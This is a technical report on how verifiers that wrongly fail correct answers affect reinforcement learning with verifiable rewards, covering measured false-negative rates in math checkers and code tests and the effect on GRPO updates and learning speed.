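# How false-negative reward noise affects reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

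## Verifiable rewards, group comparison and the wrongly failed answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using an automatic check that decides whether a response earns a reward. In mathematics, the check usually compares the final answer with a reference answer; in programming, it runs the code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers*. They trace the name RLVR to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open language model, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025.

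The check replaces a learned reward model, a second neural network that earlier methods trained to predict which responses people would prefer. It takes little compute, needs no human rater and looks hard to cheat. But the checker, a program that is sometimes itself a language model, makes mistakes. One common mistake is failing a correct answer, which gives the model being trained the same reward it would get for a wrong one.

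### The training loop

One iteration of training on a prompt has four steps, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay it out. The model first writes several independent responses to the same prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the number of them is the group size, G. A verifier (the answer checker, the test suite or the judging model) then gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. The training program turns those rewards into advantages, signed weights that measure how each rollout did against the others in its group. Finally it adjusts the model's parameters θ by

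Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where η is the learning rate, Aᵢ the advantage of rollout i, and π(yᵢ | x) the probability that the model gives response yᵢ to prompt x. A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Practical versions also clip the size of the change, and some add a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

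The usual recipe for the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained an extra network to predict how well the model ought to do on a prompt, and then rewarded it for beating the prediction. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

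Every token of rollout i receives the same Aᵢ. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a learned reward model, with 64 rollouts per question. RLVR uses the same formula with the verifier's 0s and 1s as rewards, often with smaller groups.

Suppose G is 8, 2 rollouts are correct, and the verifier marks all eight correctly. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For 0/1 rewards with k passes, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) bases its analysis on this form. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.) The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean has been subtracted. A checker that awarded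 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages, because the formula removes both the offset and the scale.

So the update compares the rollouts that passed with the ones that failed, rather than judging each against an absolute standard of quality. When all eight rollouts have the same reward, that prompt contributes no gradient.

Two variants recur in the literature. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always misses. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops that division and also the division by response length. *DAPO* (2025) keeps the division by the standard deviation but discards groups whose rollouts all passed or all failed, and samples others to fill the batch.

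### False negatives, false positives and five symbols

A false negative is a correct response that the verifier marks as wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about treasure on seven islands. The reference answer was 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a rule-based checker that looked for a match marked it as wrong.

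Unit tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The list contains two such pairs, but the unit test accepts only the pair that the reference program returns. A program that finds the other pair is correct but fails. Over-strict tests do occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which tests that a language model had written to repair weak test suites rejected the reference solution itself.

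A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier passes. One mathematics checker in the same survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

Both definitions rely on whether the response is actually correct, which depends partly on what the designer wants. In most work on RLVR, a response is correct if its final answer is right or its program behaves as specified. Gupta and Joshi point out that under a stricter standard that also required valid reasoning, a right answer reached by faulty steps would count as a false positive.

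Five quantities describe how a verifier treats a given prompt.

- The true success rate, s, is the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly.
- The false-negative rate, δ, is the share of correct responses that the verifier fails.
- The false-positive rate, φ, is the share of incorrect responses that it passes.
- The observed pass rate, q, is the probability that the verifier passes a response, correct or not.
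- Youden's index, J = 1 − δ − φ, is the verifier's net power to tell correct from incorrect.

A verifier passes some correct responses and may also pass some incorrect ones. If s is the probability that a response is correct, δ the false-negative rate and φ the false-positive rate, the observed pass rate is q = s(1 − δ) + (1 − s)φ. Equivalently, q = φ + J·s, where J = 1 − δ − φ. With false negatives only, φ is zero and q = s(1 − δ). For example, if a model solves a prompt half the time and the verifier fails a fifth of correct answers, the observed pass rate is 40%.

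J takes its name from a 1950 paper by Youden. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness, such as a coin flip or a checker that fails everything. When J is below 0, the verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones. The sign of J strongly affects the direction of learning, at least when errors are random. When φ is zero, J is 1 − δ, which cannot be negative, so false negatives alone can weaken or eliminate the signal but cannot reverse it.

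The papers use different symbols from this report. Rad and colleagues write p for the probability of a bad answer (1 − s here), and Cai and colleagues write ρ₁ for the false-negative rate and ρ₀ for the false-positive rate.

### Rejected correct answers, or correct rejected answers

The false-negative rate δ is the share of correct responses that the verifier failed. It is easy to confuse with the share of failed responses that were correct. An auditor can estimate the second share by re-marking a batch of rejected responses, which is often the easiest check to do, but this does not give δ.

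The made-up counts below show how much the two can differ. Each row describes 1,000 responses to a set of prompts, with no false positives.

| | Correct | Correct but failed | Incorrect (all failed) | δ | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 900 | 90 | 100 | 10% | 90 of 190, or 47% |
| Weak model, same verifier | 100 | 10 | 900 | 10% | 10 of 910, or 1% |
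| Weak model, worse verifier | 100 | 50 | 900 | 50% | 50 of 950, or 5% |

The verifier in the bottom row is five times as likely to fail a correct answer as the one in the top row, yet the share of its rejected answers that are correct is only a ninth as large, because it also rejects many more wrong answers. When φ is zero, this share is sδ/(1 − q), which rises with s if δ is constant. The share will therefore rise as a model improves during training, even if the verifier doesn't change. With 990 correct responses in 1,000 and the same δ of 10%, correct answers would make up 99 of 109 rejections, or 91%.

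Some published figures conflate the two quantities. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a small language model as a second check on rejected answers, says in its abstract that over 38% of model-generated responses are false negatives. In the body of the paper, the figure is 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based verifier marked incorrect. Calculating δ would also require the number of correct responses that the verifier passed. Cai and colleagues describe the finding correctly in their text, but a figure caption in the same paper gives 38% as the rate of false negatives.

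A third share, false negatives as a fraction of all responses, equals sδ. It is 9% in the top row of the table and 1% in the middle row. Cai and colleagues report this kind of figure for a rule-based checker: 10.4%, or 52 false negatives among 500 items. It is also lower than δ unless the model got every item right.

### Three patterns of rejection

Even a correctly measured δ leaves something out, namely which correct answers the verifier fails. Three patterns recur in the literature.

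Random rejection marks correct answers wrong purely by chance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that does not depend on the prompt or the response, except through whether the response is correct. Experimenters produce it by flipping rewards with a fixed probability, so δ stays constant throughout training regardless of what the model does.

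Whole-prompt rejection happens when a fault in the task makes every correct response to a prompt fail. The reference answer may be wrong, or a test may require something that isn't part of the task. On such a prompt δ is 1, and if the verifier also passes no wrong answers, J is 0. This is not rare when language models write the verifiers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of such verifiers for checking the work of AI agents, most false rejections came from verifiers that failed every test case of their task, both good and bad.

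In the last pattern, the verifier fails correct answers that have a certain property, such as a particular format or language. The decimal answer to the island problem is an example if the checker would have passed the fraction. Egashira and colleagues call any error systematic if it depends on the content of the prompt and response, which would include errors caused by a faulty reference answer. The two kinds of error are still worth separating. A model can learn to write fractions instead of decimals, which lowers δ, but it can match a wrong reference answer only by learning to give the wrong answer.

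In a hypothetical batch of 100 prompts with 8 rollouts each, 4 rollouts per prompt are correct. With a false-negative rate δ of 25%, the verifier fails 100 of the 400 correct responses.

If the rejections are random, a typical group loses one of its four correct answers. A given group loses all four with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, so nearly every prompt still has at least one correct rollout with a reward of 1. If the rejections are whole-prompt, 25 of the prompts lose all four correct answers, so the model gets no credit on them, and the other 75 lose none. If the verifier instead fails every decimal answer, and a quarter of the correct answers are decimals, the effect depends on how the decimals are distributed across the groups. If they are spread evenly, each group loses one correct answer, much as under random rejection, but the lost answer is always a decimal, so the update pushes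 the model away from decimals. If they are concentrated on 25 prompts where the model always writes decimals, those prompts lose all four correct answers, as in the whole-prompt case, at least until the model happens to try a fraction.

All three batches have the same δ and the same J. They would look identical in an audit that reported only an error rate.

### Slower learning, or a different result

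Rad and colleagues' central question is whether a noisy reward affects the "rate" or the "fate" of learning, that is, whether the model just needs more steps to reach the same accuracy or ends up somewhere different. Their mathematical analysis supports "rate" for random errors and a verifier with J above zero.

That analysis describes what happens if training continues forever, but real runs end. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that random errors also lower final accuracy when the compute budget is fixed or when a KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference copy. The argument that false negatives only slow learning also does not apply to every pattern of rejection. Egashira and colleagues observe that if a verifier fails every answer in some domain, training there can at best plateau, because it receives no useful signal. A model that tolerates a δ of 20% under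 random flips may therefore not tolerate broken tests on a fifth of its prompts.

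## How often verifiers reject correct answers, and in what pattern

In direct measurements, rule-based checkers rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. For code, the published figures count faulty tests or tasks, so they don't show how often correct programs are rejected. Almost all of this evidence comes from grading a fixed set of responses, and a verifier's false-negative rate (δ) can change once training begins.

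### Correct answers among the rejected ones

The TinyV study by Xu and colleagues used Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of over 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, wrote four responses to each problem. Among the responses that put a final answer in the required box, Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that recognises some equivalent expressions, marked 226,000 as incorrect.

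Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, re-graded those 226,000 responses against the reference answers. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a false negative only if both models judged it correct, as they did for 87,000 (38.5%). They checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The hand check covered only responses that both models had accepted, so it did not measure how many correct answers the models missed. Because both models had to agree, 87,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

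The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not δ, but we can roughly estimate δ from the counts. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. The checker rejected 226,000 of them, 87,000 wrongly. It therefore passed at most 774,000, and δ was at least 87,000/(87,000 + 774,000), or about 10%. False negatives were about 9% of all responses.

Grok-3-mini also sorted the affected prompts by cause. The most common cause was language, meaning that the reference answer or the response contained words as well as mathematics. Formatting came next, including missing spaces and different delimiters. Notation was third, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. These causes all depend on how the model writes its answer, so the rejections are mostly systematic.

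The share of rejected answers that were correct varied by source. In CN_K12, a set of Chinese school problems, it was more than half. The share also rises with the model's success rate, so the checker was not necessarily worse on CN_K12.

Gupta and Joshi cite a much lower share from Zhu and Kang, who collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as noisy labels. Of those answers, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

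### Error rates of rule checkers and model judges

Measuring δ directly has to start with the correct responses, not the rejected ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected responses from several models, and used GPT-4o to label whether each final answer matched the reference. These labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

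The paper reports recall, the share of correct responses that a checker passes. The table shows δ, which is 1 minus recall, for three widely used checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
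| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 53% |

The checkers accepted, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, and 35% to 58% in general science. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

The VERL checker mainly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical formulas, and can recognise more equivalent expressions. Rule-based checkers still miss some equivalences. Huang and colleagues show 45° being rejected when the reference answer was π/4, and a written-out formula for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n being rejected when the reference used the standard symbol. The general-science set covers fields such as physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms.

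The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that VERL's version of the original MATH checker and the DeepScaleR checker had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives than Math-Verify. The team used Math-Verify for its own training run but warned that it can still err on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers.

Replacing the rules with a language model does not reliably lower δ. On the same mathematics responses, Huang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model rejected 22% to 28% of correct answers when used as the only judge. They explain that small models can overthink simple comparisons. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size rejected 4% to 12%, and general-verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, rejected 2% to 4%.

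Cai and colleagues obtained their 52 false negatives in 500 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where the rule checker produced no false positives. A model judge made more errors of both kinds on the same set, with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Since at least 168 responses were incorrect, at most 332 were correct, and the judge rejected 81 of those, so its δ was at least 24%.

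Model judges usually accept incorrect answers more often than they reject correct ones, but Gupta and Joshi report an exception. AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. The incorrect responses in this test were artificial corruptions.

None of the re-marking described here was designed to catch faulty reference answers, because the judging models compared each response with the reference. Faulty references add to the false negatives and tend to produce whole-prompt rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL tasks, which ask for a database query that answers a plain-language question. They also cite wrong references affecting 11% of solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

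### Checkers given rewritten reference answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives without using a person or model to judge correctness. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their value, such as adding a line break or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection of a rewritten answer was a false negative.

Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates came from different settings of one library, Math-Verify, and those settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four sets of rewrites were not identical. About two-fifths of the reference answers were synthetic. Without those answers, acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

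With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. A full stop after an otherwise acceptable expression could cause one. The configuration that accepted 87.3% of rewrites never returned a wrong verdict on an equivalent answer, but it crashed or could not parse the input on the other 12.7%. A training program that gives a reward of 0 whenever the checker crashes would treat those answers as wrong.

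These acceptance rates do not give δ for any particular model, because no model uses all the rewritings equally often. Math-Verify accepted 93% of the correct mathematics answers in Huang and colleagues' sample of real responses, well above either of Xin's figures for it. The causes of rejection also differ. Xu and colleagues found that language was a more common cause than formatting, but their checker read only the contents of the answer box, where a stray full stop is less likely. Xin's results are better evidence of how much changing the settings can alter δ than of its usual size.

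### Tests that reject working code

Unit tests have a reputation for passing incorrect programs, and developers often respond by adding more tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined what happens when a language model writes these extra tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each with a reference patch that fixes it. The new tests were intended to catch incorrect patches that the existing tests had let through.

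Rajan ran each new test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the patch failed 65 (61.9%). Rajan examined six faulty tests and found a bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Every program fails a test with a wrong import path, so adding one to a task's suite would raise δ to 1 on that prompt.

The sample is small. Rajan also discarded every test that rejected the reference patch, so the 61.9% describes a model's tests before filtering, not rewards that any model received in training. Rajan cites SWEPatchTest, a 2026 study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. The other suites include both lenient and over-strict ones.

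Tests not written by a language model can also be too strict. Rajan cites OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which examined 138 hard tasks and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A task can look hard because its tests reject correct solutions, so faulty tests are probably more common among the 138 than in the rest of the benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks all had sound tests, the 82 would make up 16% of the benchmark. The share of correct solutions rejected could be different, because some of these tasks may have tests that fail only an unusual solution, while others may have tests that fail nearly every solution.

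### Few measurements come from training

Nearly all of these figures come from evaluations in which researchers collected responses or programs and marked them once. Xu and colleagues also measured false negatives during training, where they averaged about 20% of all rollouts, roughly twice the share in their fixed sample. The training questions were chosen for their low pass rates, which may explain part of the difference, because a checker that rejects correct answers lowers a question's pass rate.

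A fixed sample can also mislead because the model changes during training while the checker stays the same. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall was lower for strong reasoning models (0.92 on average) than for weaker ones. They attribute this to stronger models solving more complex problems, whose answers the rules handle badly. If so, δ would rise as a model improves. However, they compared different models rather than one model throughout training, and a model in training can also learn to write answers in the form the checker accepts.

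### Do errors cluster within a group?

All the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so their answers tend to take the same form. If one response gives an interval where the reference has an inequality, the others may well do the same, and the checker will reject them all. Because these errors are correlated, the checker can reject every correct answer in a group, which would seldom happen if the errors were independent.

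Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested whether verifier errors are correlated within a group. The study involved no training and used 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to problems from three mathematics sets. Xin calculated the intraclass correlation, ρ, which compares how much the error rate differs between groups with how much errors vary within them. A ρ of 0 means that an error on one response gives no information about the others in its group, while a ρ of 1 means that the verifier misjudges either all eight or none.

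The estimated correlation between rollouts, ρ, was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Eight rollouts with correlation ρ give as much information about verifier error as 8/(1 + 7ρ) independent ones, which is 1.7 when ρ is 0.53. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a correlation of 0.66, though Xin used a compressed version of the model and did not compute a confidence interval.

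The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and 0.69 for square roots, but only 0.09 for trailing whitespace and about zero for answers with units. A correlation near zero could mean that rejections are random, but a checker that rejected almost every answer with units would also produce one, because the groups would hardly differ.

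Prompt difficulty, which Xin acknowledges as a rival explanation, is unlikely to fully explain the overall figure. Even if the verifier rejected correct answers at random, false negatives would be more common on prompts the model usually solves, because those prompts have more correct answers to reject. The probability that a rollout is a false negative would be sδ, the prompt's success rate times the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. This lies between 0 and δ, and differences within that range cannot produce a correlation greater than δ. Random rejection would need a δ above 53% to explain Xin's estimate, far more than rule checkers show in mathematics.

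A bigger reason for doubt is that Xin calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts against the reference answers, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study. Without an independent judgment of correctness, correct answers that a checker rejected can't be distinguished from wrong ones. Wrong answers cluster on hard prompts under any verifier, so some of the 0.53 may reflect the difficulty of the prompts rather than verifier error. Shared answer formats are a good reason to expect false negatives to cluster, but how strongly they do is uncertain.

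### More rejections on hard problems

False negatives can also be more common on some prompts than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

The verifier in that study was a language model that judged solutions without a reference answer, and the researchers tested it outside reinforcement learning. It had to work out for itself whether a solution was right, which is harder for difficult problems. A rule checker only compares the response with a reference answer, so its δ may depend much less on problem difficulty.

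Weaker evidence suggests that rule checkers also reject correct answers more often on harder problems. The three checkers rejected 12% to 22% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1, which Huang and colleagues describe as challenging, compared with 5% to 8% on MATH. But this comparison is between whole datasets, and the answers in Skywork-OR1 may be harder to parse for reasons unrelated to the problems' difficulty.

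## What a wrongly failed answer does to one training update

If a group contains four correct rollouts, a verifier with a 10% false-negative rate rejects at least one of them about a third of the time. GRPO then makes each rejected rollout less probable, as it would a wrong one. The rejection also changes the advantage of every other rollout in the group, because GRPO computes each advantage using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

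### One rejection in a group of eight

In a group of 8 with 2 correct rollouts, accurate verdicts give each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier rejects one of the two correct rollouts, the mean reward falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.331. The accepted correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38, the same as the six wrong rollouts.

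| Correct rollouts | Passed | Each passed rollout | Each rejected correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Sum over correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +1.73 | none | −0.58 | +3.46 |
| 2 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.27 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | none | 0 |

The last column sums the advantages of all the correct rollouts, passed or failed, to measure how strongly the update favours correct answers overall. When the verifier rejects one of two correct answers, this sum falls by about a third rather than half, because the other correct answer receives a larger advantage. The wrong answers are also penalised less, at −0.38 each instead of −0.58. If the verifier rejects both correct answers, all eight rewards are 0 and the prompt contributes nothing.

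When the model has already solved a prompt and all eight rollouts are correct, accurate verdicts give each rollout an advantage of 0. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, that answer's advantage becomes −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. These advantages sum to zero over the correct rollouts, so the update only shifts probability from the rejected answer to the other seven and cannot favour correct answers over wrong ones.

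The update caused by a wrongly failed answer need not be small. Bay and Yearick prove that, for 0/1 rewards, the GRPO update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a difference: the mean of ∇ log π over the passed rollouts minus its mean over the failed ones. The standard deviation is 0.331 whether one rollout in eight passes or seven do. A single false negative among eight correct answers therefore gets the same multiplier as a single success in eight attempts at a hard prompt.

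Mixed verdicts on groups of correct answers are also common. With δ at 10%, a group of eight correct answers gets one 57% of the time. The resulting updates push in different directions and cancel on average if the rejections are random, but they accumulate if the verifier keeps rejecting the same kind of answer.

### The average update is 1 − δ times the clean one

Individual groups can lose a third of their signal, or all of it, so the average loss across groups is more useful. This average is simplest to calculate when advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, where a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean.

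Let r be the reward the verifier gives and r* the reward a perfect verifier would give. Cai and colleagues show that if the verifier makes random errors of both kinds, the expected value of r is J·r* + φ, where δ is the false-negative rate, φ is the false-positive rate and J = 1 − δ − φ. With no false positives, this becomes (1 − δ)r*, so a correct response earns 1 − δ on average and a wrong one earns 0.

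The expected policy gradient is then

E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)] = (1 − δ) E[r* ∇ log π(y | x)] = (1 − δ) ∇s,

where b is any baseline that does not depend on the response y. The baseline drops out because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own responses. What remains is the gradient of the true success rate s, shortened by 1 − δ.

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite such a baseline. But Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts. That factor is the same with and without false negatives, so the ratio between the two expected updates is still 1 − δ.

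The same factor appears when we count within a single group. Suppose c of the G rollouts are correct and m of those c pass. The mean-centred advantages of the correct rollouts then sum to m(1 − c/G), instead of the c(1 − c/G) a perfect verifier would give. False negatives therefore scale the group's push towards correct answers by m/c, which averages 1 − δ.

This average already includes the groups in which the verifier fails every answer. Suppose a group has two correct answers and the false-negative rate δ is 50%. The verifier passes both answers a quarter of the time, leaving the full push. Half the time it passes exactly one, leaving half the push, and a quarter of the time it passes neither, leaving none. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, or 1 − δ. Saying that false negatives halve the average push and also eliminate it in a quarter of the groups would count those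 groups twice.

What the all-fail groups add is variance. The same average arrives in fewer and more uneven pieces. A higher learning rate can restore the average, but it amplifies the random variation as well. On a hard prompt, where a group seldom has more than one correct answer, usable groups arrive 1 − δ times as often, so the noise relative to the signal grows by about 1/√(1 − δ). That is 12% at a δ of 20%. (Dynamic sampling, which replaces the all-fail groups, changes this accounting by turning some of the variance into extra generation.)

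Cai and colleagues describe the gradient from uncorrected noisy rewards as biased. Under their model of random errors, when J is above zero, the bias changes the length of the expected gradient but not its direction.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division changes the factor, because false negatives alter the standard deviation too. In a very large group the standard deviation is close to σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = s(1 − δ) is the observed pass rate. The average gap between the advantage of a correct response and that of a wrong one is (1 − δ)/σ. With a perfect verifier it is 1/√(s(1 − s)). The ratio simplifies to

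√( (1 − δ)(1 − s) / (1 − s(1 − δ)) ).

When s is close to 0, the ratio is about √(1 − δ), which is closer to 1 than 1 − δ is. Passes are rare on a hard prompt, and false negatives make them rarer, so the standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it partly offsets the factor of 1 − δ. When s is close to 1, the ratio approaches 0. A perfect verifier would pass almost every answer to such a prompt, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation would magnify the penalty on an occasional wrong answer. False negatives make the standard deviation larger, which reduces this magnification.

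The ratio is never above 1. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that, with errors of both kinds, J/σ cannot exceed 1/σ computed from clean rewards. Random errors therefore weaken the average GRPO update at every success rate, but by very different amounts.

### A model of learning speed

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for how the success rate changes during training. They treat each prompt as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among a few options with uncertain pay-offs, in which the options are types of solution. Their equation is a mean-field model, meaning that it follows the average update and ignores random variation around it. In terms of the true success rate, the equation is

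ds/dt = η · (J/σ) · [s(1 − s)]²,

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate. The term s(1 − s) appears once because a prompt teaches little when nearly all its answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and again because a given change in the model's parameters moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A fuller version of the equation adds a factor for how the model spreads its probability over different solution types. At a given state that factor is the same for clean and noisy rewards, so it does not affect a comparison of their speeds.

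Everything in the equation except J is positive (σ is a standard deviation), so the success rate rises towards 1 when J is positive, stays the same on average when J is zero, and falls when J is negative.

Speed depends on J/σ, and σ depends on both J and the kind of error. The table uses the equation to compare each of three verifiers with a perfect verifier at the same success rate. The percentages are calculated from the equation and are not results reported by Rad et al.

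| True success rate | δ = 10%, φ = 0 | δ = 50%, φ = 0 | δ = 0, φ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 69% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 58% | 58% |
| 90% | 69% | 30% | 69% |
| 99% | 29% | 10% | 71% |

The two verifiers on the right have the same J of 0.5, and their patterns mirror each other. False negatives do the most damage on prompts the model has nearly mastered, and false positives on prompts it can barely solve, where many wrong answers pass alongside the few correct ones.

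Rad and colleagues give a simpler estimate, that training with J at 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path. This assumes σ is unchanged, which would be exact for Dr. GRPO but not for GRPO. Integrating the equation with δ at 50% shows that the multiple grows as the success rate rises. Going from a 10% success rate to 50% takes about 1.5 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, going from 50% to 90% takes 2.4 times as many, and going from 90% to 99% takes 6.6 times as many. The multiple from 10% to 90% is 2.0, so the simpler estimate works as an average over that range.

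In the abstract of the version published at ICML 2026, Rad and colleagues still describe the drift as "determined solely by Youden's index". The index, J, alone determines the drift's sign, but the drift's size also depends on σ. In the bottom row of the table, two verifiers with equal J differ in speed by a factor of seven.

### The last few errors

The slowdown near the end of learning alters the shape of the curve. With a perfect verifier, σ is √(s(1 − s)), which shrinks along with the remaining error 1 − s. Once that error is small, the equation reduces to

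d(1 − s)/dt ≈ −η(1 − s)^(3/2), which gives 1 − s ≈ 4/(η²t²).

With any δ above zero, σ stops shrinking. Even when every answer is correct, the verdicts still vary, and their standard deviation levels off at √(δ(1 − δ)). The equation becomes

d(1 − s)/dt ≈ −η√((1 − δ)/δ) · (1 − s)², which gives 1 − s ≈ √(δ/(1 − δ))/(ηt).

With false negatives, the error decays as 1/t instead of 1/t². To cut the error to a tenth, a clean run late in training has to reach about 3.2 times its current number of steps, while a run with false negatives has to reach 10 times its current number.

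Without false negatives, a wrong answer to a prompt the model almost always answers correctly receives a heavy penalty because wrong answers are rare. With false negatives, the penalty is shared between wrong answers and rejected correct ones, which soon outnumber them.

When δ is small, the error's decay slows from 1/t² to 1/t only once the remaining error has fallen to about δ. At that point, learning runs at roughly 70% of its noise-free speed. With false positives alone, σ still shrinks as the model improves, so the error continues to decay as 1/t².

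Rad and colleagues cite this difference to explain why false negatives did less harm than false positives at equal J in their coding runs. But a slower tail under false negatives should make them more harmful. The speeds at low success rates fit the result better, since the starting model solved only about 13% of the validation problems.

### Small groups soften the pattern

These speeds assume groups large enough for the measured standard deviation to match its theoretical value. Rad and colleagues used groups of G = 8 in their experiments. In their model, finite groups add random drift around the average path, and this drift shrinks as 1/√G. Small groups also lower the average. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight produce 93% of the large-group gradient at a success rate of 50%, but only 54% at 5%, because so many groups contain no success.

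Their accounting extends to random false negatives. When m of the other G − 1 rollouts pass, a wrong rollout has an advantage of −√(m/(G − m)). The advantages in a group sum to zero, so whatever the wrong rollouts lose, the correct ones gain as a class. The average push towards correct answers is therefore

(1 − s) · E[√(m/(G − m))],

where each of the other rollouts passes with probability q = s(1 − δ). Dividing by the same expression with δ at zero gives the speed relative to a perfect verifier. For groups of eight, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

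| True success rate | δ = 10% | δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 90% | 82% | 40% |
| 99% | 79% | 36% |

The large-group formula understates the harm of false negatives on hard prompts and greatly overstates it on easy ones. At a success rate of 99% and a δ of 10%, it predicts 29% of the clean speed, whereas groups of eight retain 79%. The gap arises mainly because most groups of eight are all correct at that success rate and contribute nothing even under a perfect verifier, so false negatives have less signal to destroy.

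The late decay changes too. When nearly every answer is correct and the verifier is perfect, m is almost always G − 1, and the average push is about √(G − 1) · (1 − s). This push is proportional to the remaining error rather than its square root, so the error decays as 1/t even without false negatives. The 1/t² law holds only when the remaining error is well above 1/G, which is 12.5% for groups of eight. At ordinary group sizes, random false negatives slow the last stretch by a constant factor, but the decay is still 1/t.

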